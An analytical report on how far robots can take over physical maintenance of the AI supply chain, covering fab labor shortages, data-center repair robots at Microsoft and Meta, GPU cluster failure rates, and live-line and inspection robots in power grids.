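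The same article notes that data centers need far fewer people to operate than to build, so the construction shortage is weak evidence of pressure to automate repairs. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) provides some more direct evidence, citing the staffing company Kelly Services, which reports an acute shortage of skilled data-center workers. Kelly suggests recruiting from telecommunications and utility grid operations. Those industries maintain the cables and power lines that data centers rely on, so hiring from them could shift part of the shortage to that maintenance work.

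TSMC's experience in Arizona is a more direct test of the dispute about fabs. In July 2023 the company postponed the start of production there from late 2024 to 2025. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company was seeking faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers.

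Labor was clearly a bottleneck here, since a shortage of workers helped delay an entire factory's output. It was still one of four constraints three years later, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026), along with utilities (especially water), complex regulation and slow visa processing. Robots might reduce the need for visas, but they would not provide water or permits. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers in Arizona were nearing the end of three-year assignments, so the plant still relied heavily on visiting experts.

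Employment in American semiconductor and electronic component manufacturing fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026, according to AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026). Yet the report cites a projection by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics that the industry needs to add 115,000 jobs by 2030 and may fail to fill 67,000 of them. AMTEC, a staffing firm with an interest in the subject, attributes the gap to a lack of the right skills rather than of workers. It lists process engineers, equipment technicians and skilled operators as the hardest to find.

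Wages suggest that the shortage was not yet widespread in 2025. Median hourly pay for semiconductor processing technicians rose from $24.60 in May 2024 to $24.73 a year later, or about 0.5 percent, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The median rose by 3 percent for all workers and for lineworkers, and by a little over 1 percent for electricians. We would expect faster raises if employers across the country were competing hard for these workers. The comparison is rough, because each estimate draws on three years of surveys and an influx of beginners can pull a median down. It also excludes any changes in 2026.

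Collier and Cotra seem right that a lack of workers can hold back new fabs, but the Arizona delay also supports Lee's suspicion that expertise is the scarcer resource. A robot that could carry and bolt down equipment would have helped TSMC little without knowledge of how to install it. An AI system with that knowledge could also guide less experienced workers. In the debate, Cotra and Lee discussed an extreme version of this, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thought that could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a competitive cost. A chip maker could then relieve its shortage of experts and expand production while still relying on people for the physical work.

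## Repairing and replacing hardware in data centers

Microsoft has built prototype robots for repairing data-center hardware, and Meta is testing machines from several suppliers. Both companies are testing them on small, frequent jobs, such as unplugging a component and plugging it back in.

### Fixing a network link

Servers in a data center exchange data through network switches. The longer links between them are fiber-optic cables. Each end of a cable has a transceiver, a small plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. A link can stop working entirely, or it can "flap", alternating between working normally and losing much of its data. Dirt on the end of a fiber often causes flapping, which can come and go with temperature, humidity and vibration.

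Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how technicians at Microsoft repair such a link. Software detects the fault and opens a ticket, and a technician tries the simplest repair first. If the link fails again, a new ticket leads to the next step:

1. Reseat the transceiver. The technician pulls it out of its socket, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This restarts the transceiver and may improve the electrical contact, and it works surprisingly often.
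2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber. The technician separates them, inspects both and cleans whatever is dirty. A fast link can have eight or more fibers in one cable, and each needs its own inspection.
3. Replace the transceiver, and then the cable if necessary. A new cable usually has to run through the channels beside and above the racks, and its ends need cleaning too.
4. Replace the network card in the server, or the switch or one of its cards.

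Repairs usually take days, although technicians finish urgent ones within hours. Reseating a component takes less than a minute, so most of the delay in simple cases probably comes from waiting for a technician. Technicians have to reach through dense cabling, and moving one cable can disturb the links next to it. A robot could report which cables it will touch, so that software can move traffic off them first.

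Microsoft's researchers built two robots for the first two steps. One is an arm that uses cameras to find the right port, then slides a thin gripper between the cables and gently pushes them apart. It grips the transceiver by its pull tab, without pressing on the fiber, and unplugs or reseats it. The other is a cleaning unit. The arm or a technician plugs a transceiver into the unit with its cable still attached, and the unit separates the two, inspects and cleans them, and reconnects them.

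The whole cleaning operation took a few minutes. The unit inspected eight fibers in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person could. If it could not confirm that the parts were clean, it called a person. Hong and colleagues give no success rates, so we don't know how often that happened.

The robots did not carry out the last two steps. The researchers expected robots to eventually carry spare transceivers and swap them in. Their abstract lists replacing fiber cables among the tasks the robots support, but according to the body of the paper, the team was not yet working on it. Nobody had built a robot to replace the card or switch.

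*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that builds a three-dimensional model of the cables and plans how to push them aside. The paper reports high success rates in simulation and on real hardware. Microsoft Research's project page *Future AI Infrastructure* sets out much wider goals, from assembling racks to taking them out of service.

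In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Analog Devices published more detailed results for cleaning fiber connectors. They built a small test board that imitates a crowded network rack. A robot arm had to pull out a connector, brush its tip against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The robot learned each phase from about 100 demonstrations by a human operator. With two cameras, it gripped and reinserted the connector in 76 percent of attempts, compared with 36 percent with one camera.

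This was the easiest version of the task, because every other port was empty. The robot's simple two-finger gripper couldn't work cleanly among tightly packed cables. A data center would need much better results, though a robot can try again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 76 percent chance of success, five attempts in a row would all fail less than once in 1,000 times. But real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a damaged latch could make every attempt fail. A clumsy attempt could also unplug something else.

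### Levels of automation and the case against humanoids

Hong and colleagues propose five levels of data-center automation, which they adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Technicians do everything by hand |
| 1 | Operator assistance | Technicians operate automated devices |
| 2 | Partial automation | Robots do specialized tasks under supervision or by teleoperation |
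| 3 | High automation | Robots do whole tasks from start to finish with limited supervision |
| 4 | Full automation | Robots do every repair without supervision |

The cleaning unit is a Level 1 device when a technician loads it, but it can be part of a Level 2 or 3 system when the arm loads it. These levels measure how much supervision a robot needs. The deployment grades are separate and depend on whether anyone relies on the robot for real work, so a robot could reach Level 3 in a laboratory and still count only as a demonstration. Full automation (Level 4) does not require an empty building, because people could oversee the robots from elsewhere on the site.

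The researchers believe that Levels 3 and 4 will be easier to reach once Level 2 works. That seems plausible for Level 3 but less so for Level 4, which includes every rare repair, such as freeing a server from a bent rail. Robots would have few recordings of these repairs to learn from, and automating each one would save little labor. Lee's prediction that firms will automate most of a job and hire someone for the rest fits this case well.

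Microsoft's team also argues against using humanoids. Racks can be 52 units tall, or about 2.3 meters, and lifting heavy equipment out at head height or above is hard even for skilled people. Fingers also work poorly in dense cabling. Technicians sometimes pull on the cable because they can't get a finger to the transceiver, whereas a purpose-built gripper can reach it with less disturbance. The team expects many small robots that share parts to be cheaper and easier to repair than one large robot, and operators can add them gradually.

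These are good reasons to avoid a human shape, but weaker reasons to avoid general-purpose robots. A single arm on a rail could learn many tasks and would have no trouble with height. With small specialized units, each new type of repair may require another unit, and the units need maintenance. The researchers recognize this problem and want to avoid simply turning data-center technicians into robot technicians.

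### How often a large cluster needs a repair

Large AI training jobs provide some of the best data on hardware failures. They run on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and a single fault can interrupt the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper from Meta, describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware problems caused 78 percent of them.

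We can scale this rate up to 100,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, which is typical for hardware of this generation, they would fill 12,500 servers:

12.5 × 2.3 ≈ 29 interruptions a day

29 × 0.78 ≈ 22 hardware-related interruptions a day

Failures used to be more frequent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an earlier Meta job that had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which scales to about 47 a day on 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) similarly estimates one failure roughly every 30 minutes in a cluster of that size. Meta has since reduced one major cause, faulty GPU computation, partly by isolating malfunctioning machines more aggressively.

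Many interruptions do not require physical repair. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting could resolve 73 percent. At these rates, restarting would leave between 8 and 22 of the 29 daily interruptions unresolved. Software can reset some of the affected machines, so the number of physical repairs would be somewhat lower.

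IBM's experience is consistent with this range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent at IBM, where many failures need repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, 12,500 servers would have about 8 to 21 failures a day.

Counts of interruptions leave out faults that a backup component covers. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). With one or two such links per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have around two to four of these failures a day, plus failures of the links between switches.

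A reasonable estimate is therefore 10 to 25 physical repairs a day. If each takes one to two hours, including finding the machine and testing it afterward, repairs take 10 to 50 hours of work a day, enough for at most about six technicians on eight-hour shifts. This is consistent with data centers' small staffs. An analysis cited in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, found that AI data centers typically employ between 15 and 300 people.

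Waiting for repairs can easily cost more than the repair labor. Suppose 22 servers fail each day and each stays down for three days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 66 servers idle at any time would cost about $9 million a year in lost rental income. Fifty hours of technician labor a day at $50 an hour would cost less than $1 million a year. But those 66 servers are about 0.5 percent of the cluster, and hiring more technicians could also shorten the wait.

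Robots would also do little to shorten delays that originate outside the data center. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where better software cut the average time to return a machine to service from about 56 hours to 5 over six months. This best-case figure assumes that replacement hardware is available immediately. In practice, repair times depended mainly on the schedules of outside service providers.

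The same failure rates give a rough idea of how long a cluster could run without repairs. If 8 to 22 of the 12,500 servers failed each day at first and the rate per working server stayed constant, the cluster would lose 2 to 5 percent of its servers in a month and half of them in about one to three years. It would probably decline faster, because one failed switch or cooling loop can stop many servers at once.

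### Meta's trials

Meta is testing several robots on physical tasks in its data centers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 report on the tests in WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. The trade publication Techstrong IT adds details about the robots made by ABB.

| Robot | Site | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Two Watney Robotics machines with two arms each | Altoona, Iowa | Swapping network cables, since June 2025 |
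| ABB six-axis arms on four-wheeled bases | Prometheus campus, New Albany, Ohio | Reseating components |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Unnamed | Switching servers off and on |
| Simple button-pressing device | Unnamed | Restarting a Mac Mini or similar computer |

Meta also has autonomous machines that move heavy server racks and track inventory. They already operate at multiple sites, so they are further along than the robots in the table.

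The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. According to tbreak, a technology site, Meta's robots can struggle with cables on the floor, and people have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. They also need time to recharge. Better doors and more chargers would solve some of these problems without any progress in robotics. Supervision is a greater obstacle to saving labor, because a robot that works more slowly than a technician saves no time if a technician has to watch it.

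A Meta employee told WIRED that robots able to swap cables reliably might one day do up to 80 percent of the work in some jobs. The system doesn't work well enough yet, and Techstrong IT notes that the estimate is not an official Meta projection. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the worker as worrying that robots could replace 80 percent of data-center technicians, which is a much larger claim.

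Even if the estimate is right, staffing might fall by less than 80 percent. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one technician on site around the clock takes at least four full-time employees. A small data center with only one technician per shift could not cut that crew unless it left the site unstaffed at night or shared technicians with other sites.

Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. These systems pack 72 GPUs into each liquid-cooled rack. Companies buy them specifically for AI, so this limitation affects the equipment most relevant to whether AI depends on people. Robots that can handle cables in a less crowded rack might not be able to do so in a GB300 rack.

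Many companies have tested or demonstrated such robots, but Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there was still "no provable working solution." Her assessment fits what is public about Microsoft and Meta, although companies have little reason to publish operating data if their robots give them an advantage. In the two years between Microsoft's paper and the reports about Meta, robots progressed from prototypes to supervised trials in working data centers. These trials don't establish whether the robots can work reliably unsupervised.

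### Redesigning the hardware for robots

Much of the difficulty comes from hardware designed for human hands. Large cloud companies use dozens of transceiver designs, according to Hong and colleagues. The end that plugs into the switch follows a standard, but the end that a person grips varies in shape, material and stiffness. If manufacturers agreed on one pull tab, existing robots would be able to handle transceivers more easily.

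Removing cables would simplify the work further, and SoftBank, the Japanese technology company, has done this with a cableless rack. In such a rack, a server slides along rails until connectors on its back meet fixed connectors for power, data and, in some designs, cooling liquid. To replace a server, a robot would only have to pull out one box and push in another, which is similar to work robots already do in warehouses.

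Nvidia has made a related change that also helps human technicians. In January 2026, it announced that the chip trays in its Vera Rubin system contain no cables, and that assembly and servicing would be up to 18 times as fast as for its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The trays still connect to a rack, though, and the racks still need network cables between them, so some of the cabling that is hard for robots to handle remains.

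Data centers have used robots for decades for the narrow task of handling backup tapes. In a tape library, a machine moves tape cartridges between their storage slots and the tape drives. Information Age mentions these machines as an early example of data-center robotics. The work suits a simple robot because the cartridges are identical and each slot is in a known place.

Robots have also swapped whole servers in purpose-built equipment. In 2019 the American company TMGcore presented a data-center unit in which a robotic arm lifts servers out of a tank of cooling liquid and puts in replacements. The servers in the demonstration were built for that tank, and swapping servers in an ordinary rack would be much harder.

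The most ambitious version of robot-friendly hardware so far is a design study for data centers in orbit, which technicians could not easily visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a one-megawatt cluster with about 200 replaceable computing cartridges. The cartridges have standard connections for power, cooling and data, and specialized machines rather than humanoids handle them. The model predicts about 400 operations a year. About 70 of these deal with failed or worn-out parts, and most of the rest are planned upgrades.

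Turyshev calculates that fewer than about one operation in 1,000 should need outside help after the robots have retried, changed tools or sent another robot. A 100-megawatt system with 400 operations per megawatt each year would still need help up to 40 times a year. Nobody has built such a system, so these numbers are design targets, and they are an imperfect guide to buildings on Earth because they are for a system in orbit. But they show that even hardware made for robots needs very reliable robots if nobody is nearby.

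Operators would also keep using their existing servers for years after the first robot-friendly racks arrived, and replacing those servers sooner would require more new chips from the fabs. But the AI industry is growing so quickly that most of its hardware could be new within a few years, and an operator building a new site can choose the rack and the robot together.

### Patrol robots

The best-known robots in data centers do patrols and inspections, not repairs. Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that four-legged robots now patrol some of the largest data centers in the United States. They can look for intruders and do the kind of equipment inspection that Boston Dynamics sells Spot for.

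Patrolling is much easier to sell than repair because a robot can repeat the same route for thousands of hours a year. If a $300,000 robot lasts five years, costs $20,000 a year to look after and works 4,000 hours a year, each hour costs $20, close to what an American employer pays a security guard. The robot also doesn't need to touch anything on patrol, so a mistake is less likely to shut down a server.

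Robot patrols do little to speed up server repairs, since servers usually report their own faults. A robot's camera may even provide worse information than those reports. For example, the inventory robot that Meta is testing for failure inspections has a grayscale camera, so it cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Patrol robots are more useful around pipes, pumps and electrical equipment with few built-in sensors, although the operator could install more sensors instead.

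### Cooling and backup power

A data center's cooling and power equipment needs attention less often than its servers, but a failure can affect far more of the building. In a liquid-cooled data center, pumps move coolant past the chips, and heat exchangers pass the heat to equipment that releases it outdoors. If the coolant stops flowing, the chips have to slow down or shut off within minutes. When the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start.

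Automatic controls handle most of the operation. They adjust pumps and fans, switch to a standby pump when one fails, and start the generators. Maintenance is still manual. Mechanics replace pump seals, clean filters, treat the water and repair leaks. Electricians test batteries and service the switchgear that connects the building to its power supplies. The generators need test runs, oil changes and fuel deliveries.

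No robot appears to do any of these maintenance jobs in full. Meta's reported trials focus on servers, racks and network cables, and Microsoft's prototypes on network links. According to TechRepublic, Meta has also started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers each year. Many of them will probably build data centers rather than maintain them, but the programs suggest that Meta expects to need people in these trades for some time.

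One economic explanation is that a site may have thousands of identical transceivers but only a few dozen large pumps and generators, often from different manufacturers. Each repair of these larger machines involves different tools and heavy parts, and a mistake with high-voltage equipment or a coolant pipe can be very expensive. Operators can also install standby units, so a mechanic can take days to arrive.

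Julie Toth, an economist at the Australian research organization CEDA, told Information Age that data centers will always need some human supervision because of risks on site, such as the diesel they store for backup generators. That risk is a good reason to keep people nearby today, but it doesn't mean they will always be necessary, since sensors can detect a fuel leak and an operator could replace some generators with batteries.

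### Deployment grades

The table grades each task by the most advanced use the evidence supports. Cable swapping and reseating count as pilots because Meta is testing them at working data centers, even though people supervise the robots. Under a stricter standard that required the robots to save labor, both tasks would count only as demonstrations.

| Task | Deployment grade | Main evidence or obstacle |
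|---|---|---|
| Moving backup tapes | Routine use without people on site | Identical cartridges in fixed slots |
| Moving racks and tracking inventory | Routine use with people on hand | Meta's machines work at multiple sites |
| Patrolling the site | Routine use with people on hand | Robots inspect but do not repair |
| Switching servers off and on by hand | Pilot | Meta is testing a Kinova arm |
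| Reseating transceivers or other components | Pilot | Microsoft's prototype and Meta's ABB trials |
| Swapping network cables | Pilot | Meta's Watney robots are slower than technicians |
| Cleaning transceivers and fiber ends | Demonstration | Microsoft's unit calls a person if it cannot confirm that the parts are clean |
| Replacing a server in purpose-built equipment | Demonstration | TMGcore's robotic arm |
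| Replacing a faulty transceiver with a spare | No robot | Microsoft's arm can unplug and plug in, but the full swap was still a plan in 2024 |
| Cabling GB300 systems | No robot | Meta's internal assessment |
| Laying new fiber between racks | No robot | Microsoft had not begun work on it in 2024 |
| Replacing a switch, network card or server in an ordinary rack | No robot | Heavy parts, varied designs and dense cabling |
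| Maintaining cooling equipment | No robot | Few identical machines and many kinds of repair |
| Maintaining batteries, switchgear and generators | No robot | High voltages, heavy parts and fuel |

The "no robot" grades are less certain than the others, because an operator could be testing a machine privately. They also apply only to the job as a whole. A robot that can unplug a cable, for example, could already help a technician replace a switch, leaving the technician only the heavy lifting and the final checks.

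## Repairing power lines and keeping electricity flowing

In parts of China, robots routinely inspect power lines and substations. Repair is much less automated. Some utilities use robots to work on live wires, but people bring the robots to the site, set them up and usually steer them.

In an electricity grid, transmission lines carry power over long distances at high voltage, usually on steel towers. Distribution lines carry it the last few kilometers at lower voltage, often on wooden or concrete poles. Substations connect the two using transformers, which change the voltage. Large AI data centers usually take power from transmission lines through their own substations, while many smaller factories in the AI production stack rely on distribution lines. The distinction matters because China's live-line robots, which work on lines that are carrying current, are mainly for distribution lines.

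### One repair, step by step

Suppose a storm blows a tree onto a distribution line. The tree breaks a wire and an insulator, the part that attaches the wire to the pole without letting current flow into the pole.

An automatic switch cuts the power, usually in less than a second. Someone then has to find the damage. Equipment at the substation can estimate its distance, d, from the voltage V and current I that it measured during the fault:

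d = (V/I)/z

Here z is the line's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, per kilometer. If V/I is 8 ohms and z is 0.4 ohms per kilometer, the fault is 20 kilometers away. The method works well on a long transmission line without branches. A distribution line may have dozens of branches, so several places can be at the same distance, and the resistance of the tree distorts the estimate. So the crew still drives along the line or sends a drone to look for the damage.

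Next, the crew has to reach it. Lineworkers usually go up in a bucket truck, which has an insulated boom with a platform at the end. But trucks can't always reach poles behind houses, in forests or on steep slopes, and a storm that breaks a line often blocks the road as well. Workers climb transmission towers or reach them by helicopter. Most line-repair robots also ride on a truck, so mud and fallen trees can stop them too.

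The crew then makes the line safe or prepares to work on it live. To make it safe, workers open switches on both sides of the damage, test for voltage, and connect the wires to the ground in case somebody's generator feeds electricity back into the line. To work on it live, they cover nearby wires with insulation and use insulated tools. A robot takes the worker out of danger, but its arms could still touch two wires at once and cause a short circuit. Strong electric fields can also interfere with its electronics.

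Removing the broken parts requires judging the forces involved. The tree may be holding a wire under strain, and cutting the wire in the wrong place could make it whip back or pull over a cracked pole. Bolts may have rusted for decades, and neighboring poles may have different fittings.

Workers then attach a new insulator, join in a new length of wire and pull it tight. Between two poles of equal height, the wire sags by approximately

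s = wL²/(8T)

where w is the wire's weight per meter, L is the distance between the poles and T is the tension. A wire that weighs 5 newtons per meter, with 60 meters between poles and a tension of 1,500 newtons, sags by 1.5 meters. With 20 percent less tension, it would sag by about 1.9 meters and might swing into another wire. If it is too tight, it could snap in winter, when the metal contracts. A computer can easily calculate the right tension for the day's temperature. It is much harder for a machine to handle a long, flexible wire at several poles at once.

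Finally, the crew removes its grounding cables, checks that nobody is still on the line, turns the power back on and measures the voltage. Instruments do most of the measuring, so this is the easiest step to automate.

Many faults don't require a repair crew. If a branch touches a wire and falls off, for example, an automatic switch restores power within seconds. Other switches can send power around a damaged section. These systems shorten outages considerably, but a crew still has to repair the damaged section.

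### Monitoring

China's Hunan province has automated much of its power grid monitoring. According to Hunan Daily (2026), drones inspect all of the province's power lines of 35 kilovolts and above by flying preset routes, at least five times as efficiently as people on foot. Inspection robots, cameras and sensors watch its 500-kilovolt substations. Software flags anything unusual to staff in a central control room, who can also operate switches remotely.

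Other Chinese regions have similar systems. An expert quoted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) said automated grid inspections now routinely use drones, robots and AI. State Grid, the state-owned company that supplies electricity to more than 1.1 billion people, reports in its social responsibility report (*社会责任报告 2025*, 2026) that its AI tools for drone and substation inspection have run more than 1.9 million times.

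The United States has been slower to automate. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that American utilities have started using drones, but that a pilot typically still has to drive to each site to fly them. The country has 6.3 million miles of distribution lines, and utilities usually check each line for overgrown trees only once every few years.

Inspection is attractive to automate for the same reasons as data center patrols. Li's article for the news outlet Jiemian, *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, reports that State Grid plans to buy 5,000 four-legged inspection robots in 2026 for 1.5 billion yuan. That is 300,000 yuan each, about the annual cost the article gives for a human inspector.

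Monitoring can prevent some repairs by finding a cracked insulator before it fails. It can also create work, since more frequent inspections find more defects that somebody has to fix.

### Live-line robots in China

China's live-line robots typically have two arms and ride in the bucket of a truck. They strip insulation from a wire, clamp on a connector or attach a branch line while the current keeps flowing. The manufacturer Yijiahe says its robot for 10-kilovolt lines can also fit surge protectors and connect temporary bypasses.

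One of these robots carried out an urgent repair in the city of Zhenjiang in August 2025. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) reports that it stripped wire and replaced a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line in 20 minutes. The robot can locate wires and plan its movements, and operators can control it from the ground with a handheld terminal. The local company had done more than 50 live-line jobs by the end of July, but this was the first time that summer it had used a robot for one, so the robot seems to have been an occasional tool there.

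Other local companies have only just started. In January 2026, a remotely controlled robot in Tianshui, Gansu province, stripped insulation and installed grounding rings, metal fittings to which crews can later attach grounding cables. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports that the job took 25 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and that 26 provincial and municipal power companies use the technology. *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026), from China's international broadcaster CRI, describes a first trial elsewhere in Gansu at an altitude of around 3,000 meters. The robot worked in the cold but still needed a bucket truck and a remote operator.

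It is hard to tell what share of live-line work robots do. Yang (2022), in *Advanced robots ease electric grid maintenance*, reported that one brand of robot had done 10,000 jobs in about two years across 18 provinces and municipalities. That averages fewer than 300 jobs per region per year. Hunan does about 90,000 live-line jobs a year by all methods, so if it is typical, robots of this brand did around 0.3 percent of the work. The share for all robots is probably higher now, because this estimate leaves out other brands and four years of growth.

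Sales figures don't show how many live-line robots are in service either. Yijiahe's *亿嘉和科技股份有限公司关于上海证券交易所对公司2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, reports sales of 5,319 robots in 2025, twice as many as a year earlier. They brought in 319 million yuan, or about 60,000 yuan each. That seems far too cheap for a two-armed live-line machine, so most were probably simpler inspection robots. State Grid's report lists live-line robots among the products the company wants to use on a large scale, but doesn't give the number in service.

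State Grid plans to buy 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, according to Li, who cites unnamed people familiar with the plan. Besides the inspection robots, the plan includes 3,000 two-armed robots for handling equipment and responding to faults, and 500 humanoids for live-line work. The suppliers include Unitree, AGIBOT and UBTECH.

If State Grid carries out this plan, it will become an important customer of firms that have so far sold mainly to researchers, entertainers and factories. The humanoids would still be only about 1 percent of the 50,000 that Counterpoint Research expects makers to ship worldwide in 2026. They would cost 5 million yuan each, 30 times the average price of Unitree's humanoids in 2025. The price difference suggests that adapting a mass-market robot to live-line work is expensive, although the budget may include trucks, tools and other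 equipment.

If each of the 500 humanoids did one job a day on 300 days a year, together they would do 150,000 jobs a year. If each of the 26 provinces and regions that State Grid serves did as much live-line work as Hunan, this would be about 6 percent of the total. The two-armed robots could add much more, depending on how many of them repair lines.

Li also reports a target for robot "penetration" of 30 percent in key regions by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027. The article doesn't define "penetration," so a region could reach 80 percent by giving most of its crews a robot, even if the crews still did most repairs by hand.

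### Replacing the operator

Control of live-line robots is already partly automatic. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) presents a robot that combines an operator's commands with those of a program. In laboratory tests, adjusting the balance between the two made the robot's path more efficient and shortened task time. The system also detects sudden movements by the operator, which could be dangerous near a live wire. The researchers successfully tested the system on real lines by using it to connect branch wires.

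Since 2016, the engineer Zhang Liming and his colleagues have built robots that work on live power lines, and they aim to make the robots fully autonomous. China Daily's *Power grid engineer commits to autonomous robot* (2024) reports that their fifth-generation machine can work in narrow spaces because it no longer needs a bucket truck and can move into position by itself.

With better control software, the crew would still have to drive to the site, clear branches, carry parts, change the robot's tools and decide whether a pole is safe. A humanoid that could also do these tasks would take over far more of the crew's remaining work than one that only replaced the operator.

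### Robots for transmission lines

On transmission lines, utilities often use robots to hold wires while people make repairs. *Boom-mountable robotic arm*, a 1996 patent, describes a remote-controlled arm that attaches to a service truck's boom. It lifts live wires off their supports and holds them out of the way while workers replace a pole, crossarm or insulator. *Boom mountable robotic arm* (Devine and O'Connell, 2012) describes a later design with an insulated post for each wire. The patent belongs to Quanta, an American company that builds and maintains power lines. Lectura Press' *LineMaster™ Robotic Arm* promotes a commercial arm of this kind for both transmission and distribution lines.

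These arms mainly help utilities avoid outages. T&D World's *Robots Are Coming* (2015), an article by a director at a Quanta subsidiary, analyzes the replacement of supports along 34 kilometers of 230-kilovolt line. Keeping the line on during the work extended the job from 120 days to 150 and added $447,000 in labor costs. But switching it off would have cost about $6.2 million, mostly because more expensive power stations would have had to replace the electricity it carried. The live work still required 22 people, 11 of them qualified live-line workers. A utility could therefore buy many such arms without reducing its need for people.

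In the survey behind that article, eight of 25 utilities used robots for live transmission work, mostly ground-based machines such as these arms. That share has probably risen in the past decade. The arms had trouble with some common structures, including lattice towers that hold a wire in the middle.

Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, has developed robots that travel along power lines. Two of them, LineScout and LineROVer, inspect live lines and make minor repairs, according to the utility's *Advanced Robotics for Optimizing Asset Management*. In *Inspection and maintenance innovations for power transmission systems*, Hydro-Québec reports that LineScout can get past most obstacles on a line. The utility's *Inspection and maintenance innovations for overhead power distribution equipment* describes LineROVer as a remotely operated, 23-kilogram vehicle originally meant for removing ice. The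 company's other line robots, including LineRanger, only inspect. LineRanger was a prototype in 2018, when Hydro-Québec expected it to eventually cover about 20 kilometers of line a day.

A robot that hangs from a power line avoids mud and steep slopes, but it needs the line to be intact. LineScout might tighten a loose fitting above a remote valley, but it could not cross the gap if the line had fallen.

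Drones can carry tools to a line without this limitation. State Grid used one to place an ice-removing robot on a transmission line in the mountains of Sichuan. *AERIAL-CORE* (2024) describes a heavier machine that lands on a line by itself, rolls along it and uses an arm to attach devices such as markers that help birds avoid the line. It did this several times on a real line. The machine has a maximum takeoff weight of 45 kilograms and can fly for about 17 minutes, which is enough for a small installation but not for carrying long sections of wire.

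### Substations, transformers and power plants

Robots can work more easily in a substation than on a roadside pole because the ground is level, the layout is fixed, and utilities already have maps of the equipment. They have started to do some of the physical work in substations. During the renovation of a 220-kilovolt substation in Zhenjiang in June 2025, a robot stripped and welded cables and checked the connections, according to China Daily's *'Black technology' ensures power grid security during peak summer period* (2025).

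Robots that disconnect and reconnect live wires at substations are at an earlier stage. In 2026 the China Electrotechnical Society invited comments on a draft technical standard for them (*《变电站带电拆接引流导线机器人通用技术条件》编制说明*). A standard might help makers sell one design to many utilities.

Sensors can detect gases in a transformer's oil that indicate overheating or electrical faults, often early enough to prevent a failure. Technicians still replace seals, pumps and worn switches, and major repairs may require lifting out the core or sending the transformer to a factory. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons, so crews need cranes, special trucks or rail wagons, and sometimes stronger bridges along the route to replace one. Utilities often wait two years or more for a new transformer because manufacturers build them to order.

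Better components can reduce this work without robots. State Grid reports that a new Chinese tap changer, a switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage, can operate 300,000 times without maintenance. Tap changers are among the parts most likely to wear out, because they move regularly while the rest of the transformer stays still.

Power plants do most of their maintenance during planned shutdowns. A nuclear plant typically stops for several weeks every 18 to 24 months, and its owner may bring in around 1,000 extra workers to replace fuel, inspect pipes and repair valves. Gas plants also stop so that mechanics can open the turbines and replace parts damaged by heat. Robots inspect places that are too narrow or radioactive for people, but people do most of the dismantling and reassembly.

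Specialized robots also do some repair work. An award nomination from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, *2025年度贵州省科学技术奖拟申报成果公示*, describes robots for maintaining power plants, lines and substations, and names two large Chinese power-plant operators among the users. Like any nomination, it presents the project favorably, and it gives little indication of how much plant maintenance the robots do.

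### How many people a bad week needs

Utilities can schedule most plant maintenance, but storms create a lot of work at once. When Hurricane Irma struck Florida in September 2017, more than 4.4 million Florida Power & Light customers lost power. The company assembled about 28,000 workers, many from other states and Canada, and restored power to nearly everyone within ten days.

That workforce equaled more than a fifth of the power-line installers and repairers in the United States today, although it also included tree cutters, damage assessors and support staff. If each of the 3,500 humanoid and two-armed robots in State Grid's purchase plan could do the job of one of these workers, the robots would replace an eighth of the workforce. They would also need transport, charging and repair in a region without reliable power.

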